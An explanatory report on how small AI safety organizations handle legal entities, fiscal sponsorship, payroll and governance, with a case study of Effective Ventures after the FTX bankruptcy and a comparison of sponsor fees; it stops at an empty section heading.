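# Neglected operations, legal and administrative work in young AI safety organizations

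## What operations work covers and who can do it

AI safety organizations try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy work or the training of new researchers. Many are small and depend on grants from a few philanthropic funders. They also have to handle what people in the field call operations, which covers the finance, payroll, tax, contracts, hiring administration, visas, compliance and governance that let an organization function legally and from day to day. The term sometimes includes events, office management and recruiting. A new group cannot lawfully skip the legal and financial work, and because the founders are usually researchers, it often falls to people who have never done it before.

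### What a five-person group needs before its first payday

Suppose a funder has promised five researchers a grant. Before they can draw salaries from it, they need a legal entity that can receive the money, either their own or someone else's.

In the United States, the usual legal form is a nonprofit corporation with 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of charities. Donors can deduct gifts to these organizations. Many foundations will fund only these organizations because, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects*, a private foundation that funds any other kind must follow a formal monitoring procedure, known as expenditure responsibility, or risk penalty taxes.

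Getting tax-exempt status is cheap but slow. The application, Form 1023, costs $600, according to *How much is the user fee for an exemption application* from the IRS, the US tax authority. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of these applications within 191 days and had not yet assigned a reviewer to any sent after 8 September 2025. A short form costs $275 and usually takes 22 days, but as Mentes explains in *Filing the IRS Form 1023-EZ*, it is open only to organizations with gross income under $50,000 a year, which rules out a group with five salaries to pay. The IRS's *Application/notice requirement* reduces the harm from waiting by allowing a group that files within 27 months of its formation to have the exemption backdated. In the meantime, funders will not find the group in the public register of charities, and the group must still file an annual return with the IRS.

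In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *How to set up a charity (CC21a)* says founders must register most charities once income passes £5,000 a year. They must register a charitable incorporated organisation, one of the four main legal forms, whatever its income. The Commission, which regulates charities there, recommends at least three trustees with no family or other connection to one another. Trustees control the charity and normally serve unpaid, so a researcher cannot have both a salary and the final say without special authorization. The UK government's *Get funding to start a charity* says founders can start raising money before registration if the trustees and governing document are in place and they tell donors that the charity has not yet registered.

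A third option is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a US for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It can take investment as well as grants, but it lacks charitable tax status, so a foundation has to do more work before giving it a grant.

Funders differ in how much of this they want in place before they make a grant. *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants, a team with no legal entity can receive a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million. For the next stage, $2 million to $20 million, the team must have an entity, be ready to set one up quickly, or have a charity as its host. Coefficient Giving will consider public benefit corporations but does not expect to fund other for-profit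 companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for other institutions to pay, is stricter with individuals because a researcher without an organization must have an agreement with a host before applying. Charities typically receive the money about 20 business days after approval, though checks by the paying institution can add one to three months.

The legal entity then needs a bank account, a board that can approve a budget and settle disputes, and financial records that show each funder how its money was spent. Hiring employees adds further duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Legal requirements for hiring employees* lists the steps for US employers, starting with getting a federal employer tax number, without which a business cannot add anyone to its payroll. The employer then registers with its state's unemployment insurance office and verifies each recruit's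 identity and right to work on Form I-9.

British employers face a similar list. Business Wales' *Taking your first employee legal issues* includes a right-to-work check, registration with the tax authority and written terms of employment. From the day it becomes an employer, an organization must also have at least £5 million of insurance cover against injury or illness that its staff suffer through their work. The UK government's *Employers' liability insurance* gives the fine for going without as £2,500 a day. A foreign recruit may also need a work visa, in which case the group needs an employer that can apply for one.

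### Four ways to get it done

The founders can do all of this themselves. They keep full control and pay little more than filing fees, insurance and some software. But the work takes up research time that the grant was meant to fund. The founders also have to learn tax and employment law as they go, and mistakes carry penalties.

A second route is to use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and holds money for a project and takes legal responsibility for it, usually for a percentage fee. The team is then called a sponsored project. This is the quickest way to become fundable, because the sponsor already has tax status, a bank account and often payroll. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts the usual fee at 10–15% of donations for full administrative support. For first grants from Coefficient Giving, that is $20,000–$30,000 at the bottom of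 the range and $200,000–$300,000 at the top. A larger grant usually means more staff and paperwork, but hardly ten times as much, so sponsorship looks like the best value for the smallest groups. The team also gives up some control, because the sponsor makes the final decision on spending, and a purchase that would take a founder five minutes may have to wait for approval.

The supply of fiscal sponsorship is also limited. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 US fiscal sponsors across all charitable fields and found that they turned away one project for every two they took on. A quarter had suspended intake at some point in the year, and 80% of those gave lack of operating capacity as the main reason. Nearly half of the 100 either did not track the full cost of their service or were unsure of it. The survey went to 696 organizations, so the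 100 that answered may well be the better-run ones. A founder who hands administration to a sponsor therefore depends on the sponsor's own administration being well run.

An operations provider is a firm or charity that handles finance, payroll, entity set-up or contracts for other organizations without becoming their legal host, so they remain the employer and remain liable. Impact Ops, a British example, started in April 2023 and is funded by client fees. The firm's *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact* reports more than 50 active clients, income of over $1 million in two years and help for more than 15 projects in registering entities or building the systems around them. Impact Ops built a dashboard of fund balances for one client, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which could not easily see the state of its own books. By mid-2026 the firm supported about 40 organizations,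 according to Musyimi, who was writing for it. A provider suits a small group because the group rarely has a full week's work in tax, payroll or recruiting and can buy a few hours of each. The founders still have to brief the provider, sign what it prepares and know enough to notice when something is missing.

Last, the group can hire a senior operations person. Impact Ops advertised one such post of its own, with a focus on AI safety clients, at £60,000 to £75,000. Hiring keeps control, and knowledge of how the organization works, inside the group. But one hire does not cover everything. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an advice organization that works closely with the field, the chief operating officer of a small team may run hiring rounds or events, while payroll and taxes "are almost always delegated to staff or external consultants".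 The guide also draws on two surveys of AI safety organizations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. It adds that research tends to win more acclaim than operations, which may be part of the cause. 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into such careers, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm for the work somewhat, but employers themselves reported the hiring difficulty.

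Groups combine these routes. A team might start under a sponsor, pay a provider a year later to set up the team's own legal entity, and then hire someone to run operations.

### How a grant becomes a salary under a fiscal sponsor

Fiscal sponsorship covers arrangements with quite different legal consequences. *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), by the US charity law firm Adler & Colvin, sorts them by letter, following a handbook by the firm's lawyer Gregory Colvin. Most cases fall under Model A, also called comprehensive sponsorship, in which the project becomes legally part of the sponsor, or Model C, in which the sponsor makes grants to a project that stays outside it. Of the sponsors that Petkeviciute and colleagues surveyed, 72% offered Model A, 68% offered Model C and 48% offered both, so a founder cannot tell from a sponsor's name alone which model is available.

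For a research group under Model A, the money travels like this:

1. The team finds a sponsor whose own charitable purposes cover the research. The two sides sign an agreement on fees, spending approval, reporting and the terms on which the project may leave.
2. The funding application goes out on behalf of the sponsor, which is the legal grantee. The project may have a website and a name of its own, but in law that name is at most a trading name of the sponsor.
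3. The funder checks the sponsor's tax status and the agreement, then pays the sponsor. The sponsor takes its fee and holds the rest for the project's purposes.
4. The project's leader chooses whom to hire. The sponsor issues the employment contract and adds the new researcher to its own payroll and insurance. If the researcher needs a visa, the sponsor applies for it.
5. On payday the sponsor pays the salary, deducts tax and charges the cost to the project's balance. It also files the returns.

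Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, says it holds their funds, provides contracts, enables them to pay salaries and expenses, files returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

Model C adds a second grant, from the sponsor to a separate entity without charitable status, which the team has or sets up and the sponsor vets in advance. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* stresses that people from the team must raise money as authorized agents of the sponsor, because if the entity raises money for itself, the sponsor becomes a mere conduit and donors lose their tax deduction. The funder may restrict its grant to the project's charitable purpose but may not require the sponsor to pass the money to the team's entity. The sponsor itself decides to regrant the money, sometimes by reimbursing expenses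 afterward, and collects reports on the spending. The team's entity pays the salaries.

A Model C sponsor solves the tax status problem but not the payroll problem. The five researchers still need an employer number, insurance, contracts and someone to file their taxes. *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*, from the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, therefore recommends the comprehensive model as "particularly valuable when a project has employees".

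| | Model A: project inside the sponsor | Model C: sponsor regrants to a separate entity |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's legal grantee | The sponsor | The sponsor, which then makes its own grant |
| Employer of the staff | The sponsor | The project's entity |
| Liable for the project's debts, claims and payroll taxes | The sponsor | The project's entity |
| Owner of assets and results | The sponsor | Usually the project's entity, subject to the agreement |
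| Usual fee | 10–15% | 4–9% |

The sponsor's liability under Model A protects the team, but it also explains most of what teams dislike about sponsors. A charity that lets one project spend money on non-charitable purposes can lose its tax status, which would hurt all its other projects, so it has good reason to query an unusual contract. A project's unspent grant also belongs to the sponsor, and that money may be at risk if the sponsor gets into financial trouble. Legally, as Adler & Colvin put it, "The sponsor is in the driver's seat," and founders who think of it as a back office can easily miss the risk to their grant.

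The same lawyers describe a Model F, in which a nonprofit or a company writes the checks and keeps the books for an organization that already has its own charitable status and makes its own decisions. Some people also call this fiscal sponsorship, but it is what an operations provider does.

Part of the confusion comes from the law. The US tax code does not mention fiscal sponsorship, as the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) points out. The practice rests on IRS guidance, private rulings and practitioners' habits. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026) cites IRS rulings from 1962 and 1968 and refers readers to Colvin's handbook for the models. The bill would require disclosures, which its supporters want as a check on groups that use sponsors to escape scrutiny. The Ways and Means Committee passed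 it by 23 votes to 15 in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026). Nonprofit leaders have asked Congress to withdraw and rework it, as Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) records, and the Treasury plans its own changes to charities' annual return. Either the bill or the Treasury's changes would probably give sponsors more paperwork.

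### The claim that founders treat operations as an afterthought

People who work in operations often say that new groups normally have nobody doing this work, though with four routes available they have little excuse. In 2026 an operations specialist with twelve years at early-stage nonprofits in other sectors made this complaint to the AI safety community on an online forum, describing four traps of an organization's first year.

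Young AI safety organizations can fall into four traps in their operations work. The first is having no governance, meaning no board, no agreed rule about who decides what, and no basic policies. Founders think it is too early for these until a funder, a new hire or a quarrel forces them to address the gap. The second is putting off legal groundwork such as data protection, checks on the source of funds and proper records of board decisions. Someone who built these from scratch at a nonprofit fund said the organization could not legally have taken money or hired people without them. The third is that teams of more than two people don't set up a regular routine for dividing up work, so everything ends up going through the founder. The fourth is hiring in the wrong order, by filling the most visible gap when the most useful recruit for a researcher-founder is often someone to take over operations.

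She acknowledged that she was new to AI safety and had no case histories from it, and she asked readers to correct her. She argued that the traps look much the same in every sector. She also has an interest in the conclusion, since she makes her living from operations work and offered to compare notes with founders. Her list is best read as a hypothesis drawn from other sectors.

The four traps also need different kinds of proof. Missing insurance or an unregistered payroll is a breach that anyone can check against the rules, and a Model A sponsor would handle much of it. Whether a team meets often enough, or should have hired an operations manager before a third researcher, is a management judgement that no sponsor will settle. Delay can also be reasonable. A team testing an idea for nine months, with a funder willing to pay individuals, may be right not to set up a charity it might have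 to dissolve. The claim holds only if putting the work off causes more trouble than doing it early would have, and founders misjudge how much.

Evidence on that point is uneven. Legal duties are the best documented, since governments publish them. Evidence about particular organizations comes mostly from first-person accounts by founders, staff and hosts. Some of them sell operations services, and groups that managed without trouble have little reason to write about it. Surveys of employers show which posts are hard to fill, but not what happens when those posts stay empty. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from outside the field, in a randomized experiment and in studies of start-up companies.

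## Effective Ventures: a fiscal sponsor that outgrew its administration

The best-documented case of neglected operations in and around AI safety is that of Effective Ventures, a fiscal sponsor that hosted some of the field's better-known groups. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Effective Ventures consists of two charities, one British and one American, with separate boards. The gaps in their administration became expensive when a major funder went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later the boards decided to turn every project into an independent organization.

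The evidence is better than usual for this subject. It includes audited financial statements, a regulator's findings, and a long public account from 2024 by the man who became chief executive of the US charity in January 2023. He wrote it partly to persuade other organizations to take governance and operations more seriously. He also led many of the reforms he describes and was not there for the years before them, so the regulator's findings carry more weight where the two overlap.

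### Two projects become a dozen

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella organization for two young projects: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. The umbrella organization was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of its projects, which runs conferences and supports local groups, had the same name and kept it when the umbrella organization became Effective Ventures.

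The administrative staff started out inside that project. They soon also worked for 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and two others, then for newer and smaller projects, and became a separate team at the end of 2021. In September 2022 the team renamed itself EV Ops and said it had spent about nine months expanding to support more organizations.

By November 2022, Effective Ventures hosted eleven named projects and three individual researchers. The projects included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses for people who want to work on problems such as AI safety. Others made grants, advised wealthy donors, published a magazine or ran a conference venue.

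The British charity's income grew much faster than its staff. Income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million in the year to June 2022, while the number of employees rose from 29 to 49, according to the charity-data page *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Those totals probably include the US charity, which the British one controlled until December 2022.

Neither charity had a chief executive. Volunteer boards made the decisions for all the projects, whose combined budget exceeded $100 million. Board members worked more hours than is normal at a nonprofit, but they oversaw so many projects that each got less attention than a typical nonprofit gets from its board. The only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in Britain. The US charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. The British charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022,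 according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). Effective Ventures also had no rule for what would happen if a project ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others.

Effective Ventures did have written financial procedures, provisions on conflicts of interest, and policies on checking donors and on whistleblowing. But staff did not follow the financial procedures consistently, nobody had trained the trustees to recognize a conflict of interest, and some employees may not have known that the whistleblowing policy existed. A founder who copies another charity's policies could end up in the same position if nobody has time to apply them. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before November 2022 but had done little about them.

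### How one funder's bankruptcy affected every project

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Effective Ventures had been counting on millions from FTX's charitable foundation over the following years. Two trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity also had roles at the foundation, one as its chief executive and the other as an unpaid adviser to its grant fund.

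Some projects had already spent grants that the foundation had promised but not yet paid. An independent group that does this soon runs short of cash and notices, but a sponsor keeps paying a project's salaries and invoices, so the gap appears only in the sponsor's books. The sponsor cannot properly fill it with grants that donors gave for other projects, so it has to use unrestricted money, which a charity may spend on any of its purposes. In effect, these projects were spending a common reserve that nobody had allotted to them.

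The common reserve was also small. A sponsor with tens of millions in its accounts may have very little available to rescue a project. In June 2023 the British charity held £46.9 million in net funds but only £1.6 million in free reserves, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). The rest was restricted grants, money the trustees had set aside, and fixed assets such as property. A year later free reserves were negative £1.3 million, because the charity's fixed assets, nearly all of them up for sale, exceeded its total unrestricted funds. The charity later wrote off £8.6 million on one property, the conference venue Wytham Abbey, and sold it for £6 million in November 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*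 (2025).

After the bankruptcy, Effective Ventures required projects to keep enough money in hand to cover a set period and clarified when they could spend. The US charity's chief executive advises nonprofits to ask donors for money in advance. A five-person group also faces the temptation to spend money before it arrives, since a funder can approve a grant months before paying it.

Shared liability was a larger problem. Because the projects were legally part of their sponsor, anyone with a claim over one project's grant had a claim against the charity that employed the other projects' staff. The FTX bankruptcy estate made such a claim to recover money for creditors. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had settled by paying the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million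 of this, which implies that the American one paid about $22.5 million.

Projects with no connection to FTX paid nothing toward the settlement. The money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about this use and supported it. But for many months nobody could promise the projects this. In some jurisdictions, a donor's restriction can protect a gift even from the charity's creditors, if the charity has managed its finances correctly. Effective Ventures took time just to work out how much FTX money it had. Staff had to establish which of the two charities held it, which companies counted as part of FTX, how much the projects had already spent and which promised grants had never arrived.

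The legal risk also limited what staff could say. In November and December 2022, anyone at Effective Ventures who wanted to comment publicly on FTX needed central approval. Lawyers had repeatedly warned that public statements were risky. A statement might have helped a project that depended on the effective altruism movement's trust, but any resulting lawsuit would have affected every project, including those with no wish to discuss FTX. Management therefore applied one cautious rule to everyone. It relaxed the rule slightly in late December and much further in February 2023, after which staff needed approval only for comments on Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX.

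The board also told Giving What We Can to stop a drive for new pledges. The project's director at the time attributed this to a cautious general rule and a board with no time to consider exceptions.

Managers were fairly sure throughout that the communications rule was too strict. When they pressed the outside lawyers for reasons, the advice often turned out to be broader than necessary. But narrowing the rule required understanding legal privilege, which lets a party withhold certain communications with lawyers from an opponent and works differently in Britain and the United States. The few people who could do this had more urgent work. Even after the rule changed, some staff stayed quiet because they were confused or scared. The chief executive thinks the rule damaged trust and made it harder for people to understand what had happened. He is still unsure whether adopting it was a mistake,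 because it may have prevented lawsuits.

### The price of doing legal work late

He calls the cost of postponed legal work "legal debt". An outside lawyer costs more than one on staff, and one who has to be available at short notice costs more still. Effective Ventures had not built a legal team before the crisis, so it paid these higher rates for policy and compliance work that it could have done earlier. It also chose law firms in a hurry, with mixed results, and changing firms halfway through a case would have meant paying the new one to catch up.

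One such piece of work was a written agreement between the British and American charities on the independence of their boards, how they would share resources and how they would communicate. The need for it had little to do with FTX, since regulators expect to know which charity is responsible for what. The chief executive says that Effective Ventures could and should have settled this long before, but it did so during a regulatory inquiry and alongside other reforms. Effective Ventures struggled to find staff for the work. One person who wanted a career writing this kind of policy was reluctant to do it under such scrutiny.

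Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, not counting staff time. Most of that bill was probably not legal debt, since a well-run charity in the same position might have wanted the same investigation. The chief executive does not say how much the delay cost.

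He accepts that some organizations may be right to follow the advice start-ups often hear, not to worry too much about compliance at first. But he warns against it for those that have grown large or attract public attention. A group of five with one grant and no press coverage can reasonably leave some policies for later, though not its payroll or insurance.

The shortage of people slowed everything else. Even after both charities had chief executives, their boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. At the end of December 2022, someone told the future US chief executive that the coming weekend would include their first day off since the bankruptcy. A few weeks later, one person left during a lull, thinking the team no longer needed them, and several new problems arose almost at once.

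Some colleagues argued against hiring because nobody had time to run a recruitment round or train a newcomer. The chief executive now thinks they were wrong, and that the team should have let some urgent problems wait while it recruited. This is probably the most relevant part of the story for small AI safety groups. Recruiting is hardest when staff have no spare time, which is also when they most need help, and that is a good reason to hire earlier.

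### The Charity Commission's findings

The British charity reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission eight days after it happened. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024.

It confirmed that the charity had neglected its financial policies as its income grew. Until October 2022, the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. This mattered because it was not always clear whether the two trustees with roles at FTX's foundation were acting for the charity or for its funder.

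The Commission also found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees (Charity Commission, 2024) and no sign that anyone had mismanaged a conflict of interest over FTX's grants. After the bankruptcy, the trustees had quickly set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity still held. They had also obtained a defence from the National Crime Agency in case handling that money later counted as money laundering. The Commission reported no wider pattern beyond a past safeguarding incident involving a trustee, but advised more robust procedures.

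Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is accurate about the trustees' conduct, but the Commission also called the lack of financial control a weak point, which the charity had since remedied.

The inquiry did not settle how much of the damage came from poor administration. Better bookkeeping at Effective Ventures would not have kept FTX solvent, and FTX's estate would probably have wanted its money back from a perfectly run charity too. The chief executive doubts that even the donor checks he later introduced would have caught the fraud, because the database behind them relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. But earlier work on operations could have prevented some of the legal fees, much of the overwork and the spending of grants that had not been paid.

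The British charity also filed its accounts late for the year to June 2022, submitting them in October 2023, 159 days after the deadline, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns*. It filed on time the year before and in the two years after. The deadline fell during the inquiry, so the delay may have resulted from the crisis rather than an older habit.

### Experience or shared values

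Effective Ventures spent 2023 repairing its administration. It appointed a chief executive for each charity, more experienced finance managers and a full-time legal team. A written scheme set out which decisions belonged to the board, the chief executive and the project leaders. Board members had to declare conflicts of interest at every vote, and staff checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Both boards changed completely. Five trustees of the British charity resigned between August 2023 and March 2024, and the search for replacements put more weight on operational experience and less on backgrounds in fields like philosophy.

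The US chief executive concluded that organizations in effective altruism often undervalue experience compared with intelligence and shared values, especially in specialized work. He argues that accounting has established methods that suit almost any charity, so a charity should simply hire an accountant. Research into which causes deserve money is different, because the researcher's values affect the answer. He places law in between, and prefers a generalist lawyer on staff who shares the organization's aims and can question outside specialists, because they tend to recommend the option with the least legal risk.

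Two people who knew firsthand about some of the sponsor's problems replied that their own evidence was less clear. One had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts. To support the case, they made a spreadsheet of every major problem they knew of and whether people from outside effective altruism had helped. To their dismay, the outsiders had done better in some cases and the insiders in about as many others. The second person did something similar and also found stark examples in both directions.

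The person with the spreadsheet also thought that people who talk about shared values confuse sincerely trying to do the job well, which is very valuable, with only professing to care about the mission, which is not. The chief executive answered that their views might be compatible. He wanted expertise to count for more because the organizations he knew favored shared values so heavily, but he agreed that shared values sometimes mattered most.

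Another reader asked whether the experts had arrived only after a problem had developed. If so, they had to work within arrangements designed by insiders, and a poor result would not show that hiring them at the start was a bad idea. The objection is reasonable, but outsiders cannot settle it because neither of the two set out the cases behind their tallies. The tallies also cover only major problems, which are mostly crises, where knowing the organization and its people helps a great deal. They would not include a payroll that runs correctly every month. They therefore give a new group little reason to avoid a professional bookkeeper, but some reason to be careful about handing an outsider the decisions that depend on judgement.

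### The projects leave

The British trustees decided in November 2023 to move every project into its own legal entity, and the two charities announced the plan the next month. They expected it to take one to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and separation meant that a lawsuit or scandal at one would no longer threaten the rest. Each project would also get a board that oversaw only that project. The chief executive still saw a need for fiscal sponsors but thought starting a new one would be better than reforming Effective Ventures, which had two boards and two chief executives.

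The British charity's annual reports give the dates on which the main projects left it:

| Project | Date of spin-out |
|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |
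| Centre for Effective Altruism, including EA Funds | Still inside in early 2026 |

The first project left within about three months of the decision, and the seventh after seventeen months. Giving What We Can set up charities in Britain and the United States, with a Canadian one to follow. It soon reported more control over its operating costs and faster processing of some donations, including bank transfers and gifts of stock. 80,000 Hours created two entities, with one person sitting on both boards. These accounts come from the projects themselves, which had chosen to make the change, and omit what the extra administration cost them. The US chief executive expected the burden to be heaviest for the smaller organizations.

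In January 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that leaving Effective Ventures would take 12 to 24 months. As the sponsor's largest project, it had to set up legal entities, hire staff, and deal with visas and intellectual property. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of this. *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) describes a grant of $460,000 to the British charity and a separate grant to the American one.

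During 2025 the Centre's operations team grew from 5 people to 16, while its whole staff grew from 42 to 66, so operations went from about an eighth of the organization to about a quarter. Nine of the year's recruits came from the sponsor's operations team, so part of the work moved from one employer to another. The comparison with a small research group is loose, because the 16 also handle recruitment, an office building and grant administration. Still, it suggests how much work a sponsor can do for a project without adding to the project's staff count.

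In early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that leaving Effective Ventures was taking longer than planned and that it now hoped to do so in early to mid-2026. By then it was the last project left, having absorbed the grantmaker EA Funds the previous July. A reader asked why it should leave a sponsor that had no other projects. The Centre answered that it wanted a structure designed for one organization. For example, it said, Effective Ventures needs a chief executive in each country, while the new arrangement needs only one. Effective Ventures' British charity takes no new projects, and its trustees, who signed its latest accounts in January 2026, expected it to close in 2026 or later.

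### Shared risk against a floor for administration

While the projects were still together, a writer who had once run a small project under a different sponsor argued that people in effective altruism were underestimating the drawbacks of the arrangement. These drawbacks grow as the projects do, and they are harder to notice than the benefits because they consist largely of things people decide not to do. If one project's mistake can hurt all the others, the simplest response is for everyone to take fewer risks. Even when nobody would object to a plan, someone still has to ask all the others, and a busy person may drop the idea before asking.

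Her main example was a leader at one of the sponsored projects who had wanted to comment publicly on a controversial subject, which Effective Ventures refused to allow. The story became less clear when she checked it. The leader had written the comments in anger and given up fairly quickly, and the sponsor might have agreed to a later draft. She offered to let the leader tell the story under their own name, but the leader did not feel able to without consulting colleagues, which would have taken several people's time. She took this as a further example of the problem. The episode is weak evidence that the sponsor suppressed anything valuable, but it shows how much negotiation a few paragraphs could require.

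She also thought that sponsorship gets people used to payments and invoices in unfamiliar names, which makes a suspicious payment easier to miss. She concluded that several large organizations should probably not share a legal entity, but that sponsorship still makes sense for short projects and new groups.

The head of a small research group under Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also acts as a sponsor, disagreed with part of this. His group was already set up independently when it chose to join a sponsor, because he did not want to hire anyone for operations, even part-time. The sponsor supplied people who knew the work and would replace his contact there if that person left. It also took a close interest in his group's finances, and he expected it to object to any dubious practice, or even to remove the group. In his view, a good sponsor ensures a minimum standard of administration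 but does little to improve a project's research or strategy.

She replied that these benefits come from active management, which a shared legal entity does not provide by itself. As she understood it, Effective Ventures had approved things as a formality until the crisis, when it was too late to fix the problems, so the absence of trouble at another sponsor was not very reassuring. He answered that Effective Ventures had been organized too hastily for something so complex, and that an expert who spent enough time looking could probably have seen this beforehand.

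The Commission's findings partly support both of them. Before 2022 the British charity could hardly have set a financial floor for its projects, because it had no finance team and did not consistently follow its own policies. After the repairs it was better able to, but the projects still shared one another's legal risks, which good administration could not change while they were all inside a single charity. A new group choosing a sponsor should therefore find out who does the sponsor's accounts and legal work, and how large and how exposed its other projects are.

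## Apollo Research, Timaeus and others: joining, leaving and losing a host

Few new AI safety groups have a sponsor as large or as troubled as Effective Ventures. A typical new group has a single grant, a handful of researchers and nobody assigned to read its host's agreement closely. The terms hardly matter while the host pays salaries on time, but they start to matter when the host refuses a request or runs out of money, or when the group wants to leave.

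### Timaeus joins Ashgro

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. It worked remotely, had just hired its first research assistants, and had one grant of about $142,000, raised through the funding platform Manifund. It could have used another $500,000 immediately and hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million in spring 2024. The founders had begun planning only in June 2023. At the speed the IRS was working in early 2026, getting charitable status would have taken longer than all their preparation.

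They joined Ashgro, a US charity set up in 2022 that hosts AI safety projects. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it generally offers Model A sponsorship, so the project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles accounting and legal and tax compliance, and project leaders can check their remaining balance online. It can host projects in most countries, which suits a remote team. It is meant for projects that are temporary or too small to run their own charity, such as a new five-person policy group. Before joining, such a group would need to consider that charity law bars Ashgro's projects from supporting candidates for office and limits how much they can do to influence legislation.

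Ashgro charges 5–10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. On Timaeus's first grant, the fee comes to between $7,100 and $14,200, which leaves at least $127,800 for research. Even $14,200 would not have paid for a part-time administrator.

Other hosts would have offered different terms. Rethink Priorities does the most for its projects. Its sponsorship team of five runs hiring rounds, arranges US and British work visas, plans events and reviews grant applications. It employs people through its own entities in the US and Britain, and elsewhere through an employer of record, a company that legally employs someone on another organization's behalf. By the end of 2025, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the team had brought 114 people into its sponsored projects, recruiting 42 of them itself, and had obtained 32 visas. It had also received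 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, about one for every thirteen inquiries. Some inquiries probably came from people who never found funding.

Convergence Analysis leaves more to the team, which must raise its own money and do its own recruiting. It requires at least $100,000 in yearly spending and promises an answer within two weeks of a first call, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Timaeus would have met the minimum if it had spent its grant within about seventeen months. SparkWell, a program of the charity Anti Entropy, takes projects for 6, 12 or 24 months and prepares them for independence. AI Safety Brazil, one of its first projects, was on the 24-month track.

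The table applies these hosts' published fees to Timaeus's $142,000 and includes two sponsors from outside AI safety for comparison. The figures come from Ashgro, Convergence Analysis, *Announcing SparkWell*, Rethink Priorities, Superbloom (2026) and Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

| Host | Published fee | Cost on a $142,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | $7,100–$14,200 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $9,300 |
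| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | $9,940 |
| Superbloom | 10% of the first $500,000 a year, then 7% | $14,200 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | $19,880 or more |
| Educopia | 15% of revenue (Model A, projects joining after June 2026) | $21,300 |

The percentages are not quite comparable. A fee on revenue is due when the grant arrives, so a project that raises two years of funding and leaves after one may have paid for a year of service it never used. A fee on spending avoids this. Rethink Priorities' higher fee also covers recruiting and visa work that a team elsewhere would have to do itself or pay for separately.

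Hosts publish favorable testimonials on their websites. Apollo Research's chief operating officer credits Rethink Priorities with a much faster launch, and the director of Epoch, which studies trends in AI, says Rethink Priorities saved hundreds of hours of work. On Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, Timaeus's director calls the sponsor responsive and knowledgeable. The hosts chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of the average project's experience, but the people quoted ran organizations under these arrangements.

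Open Philanthropy later listed a grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus for operating expenses. A host charging 5–10% would take $77,850 to $155,700 of a grant that size, roughly the cost of employing a senior operations person.

Because the sponsor is the legal grantee, public records list it as the recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for a $165,000 recommendation for the Agent Foundations Field Network. Ashgro's tax return also lists a $30,000 grant that Timaeus wanted to make to Effective Ventures' US charity in 2024.

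### What a host can refuse

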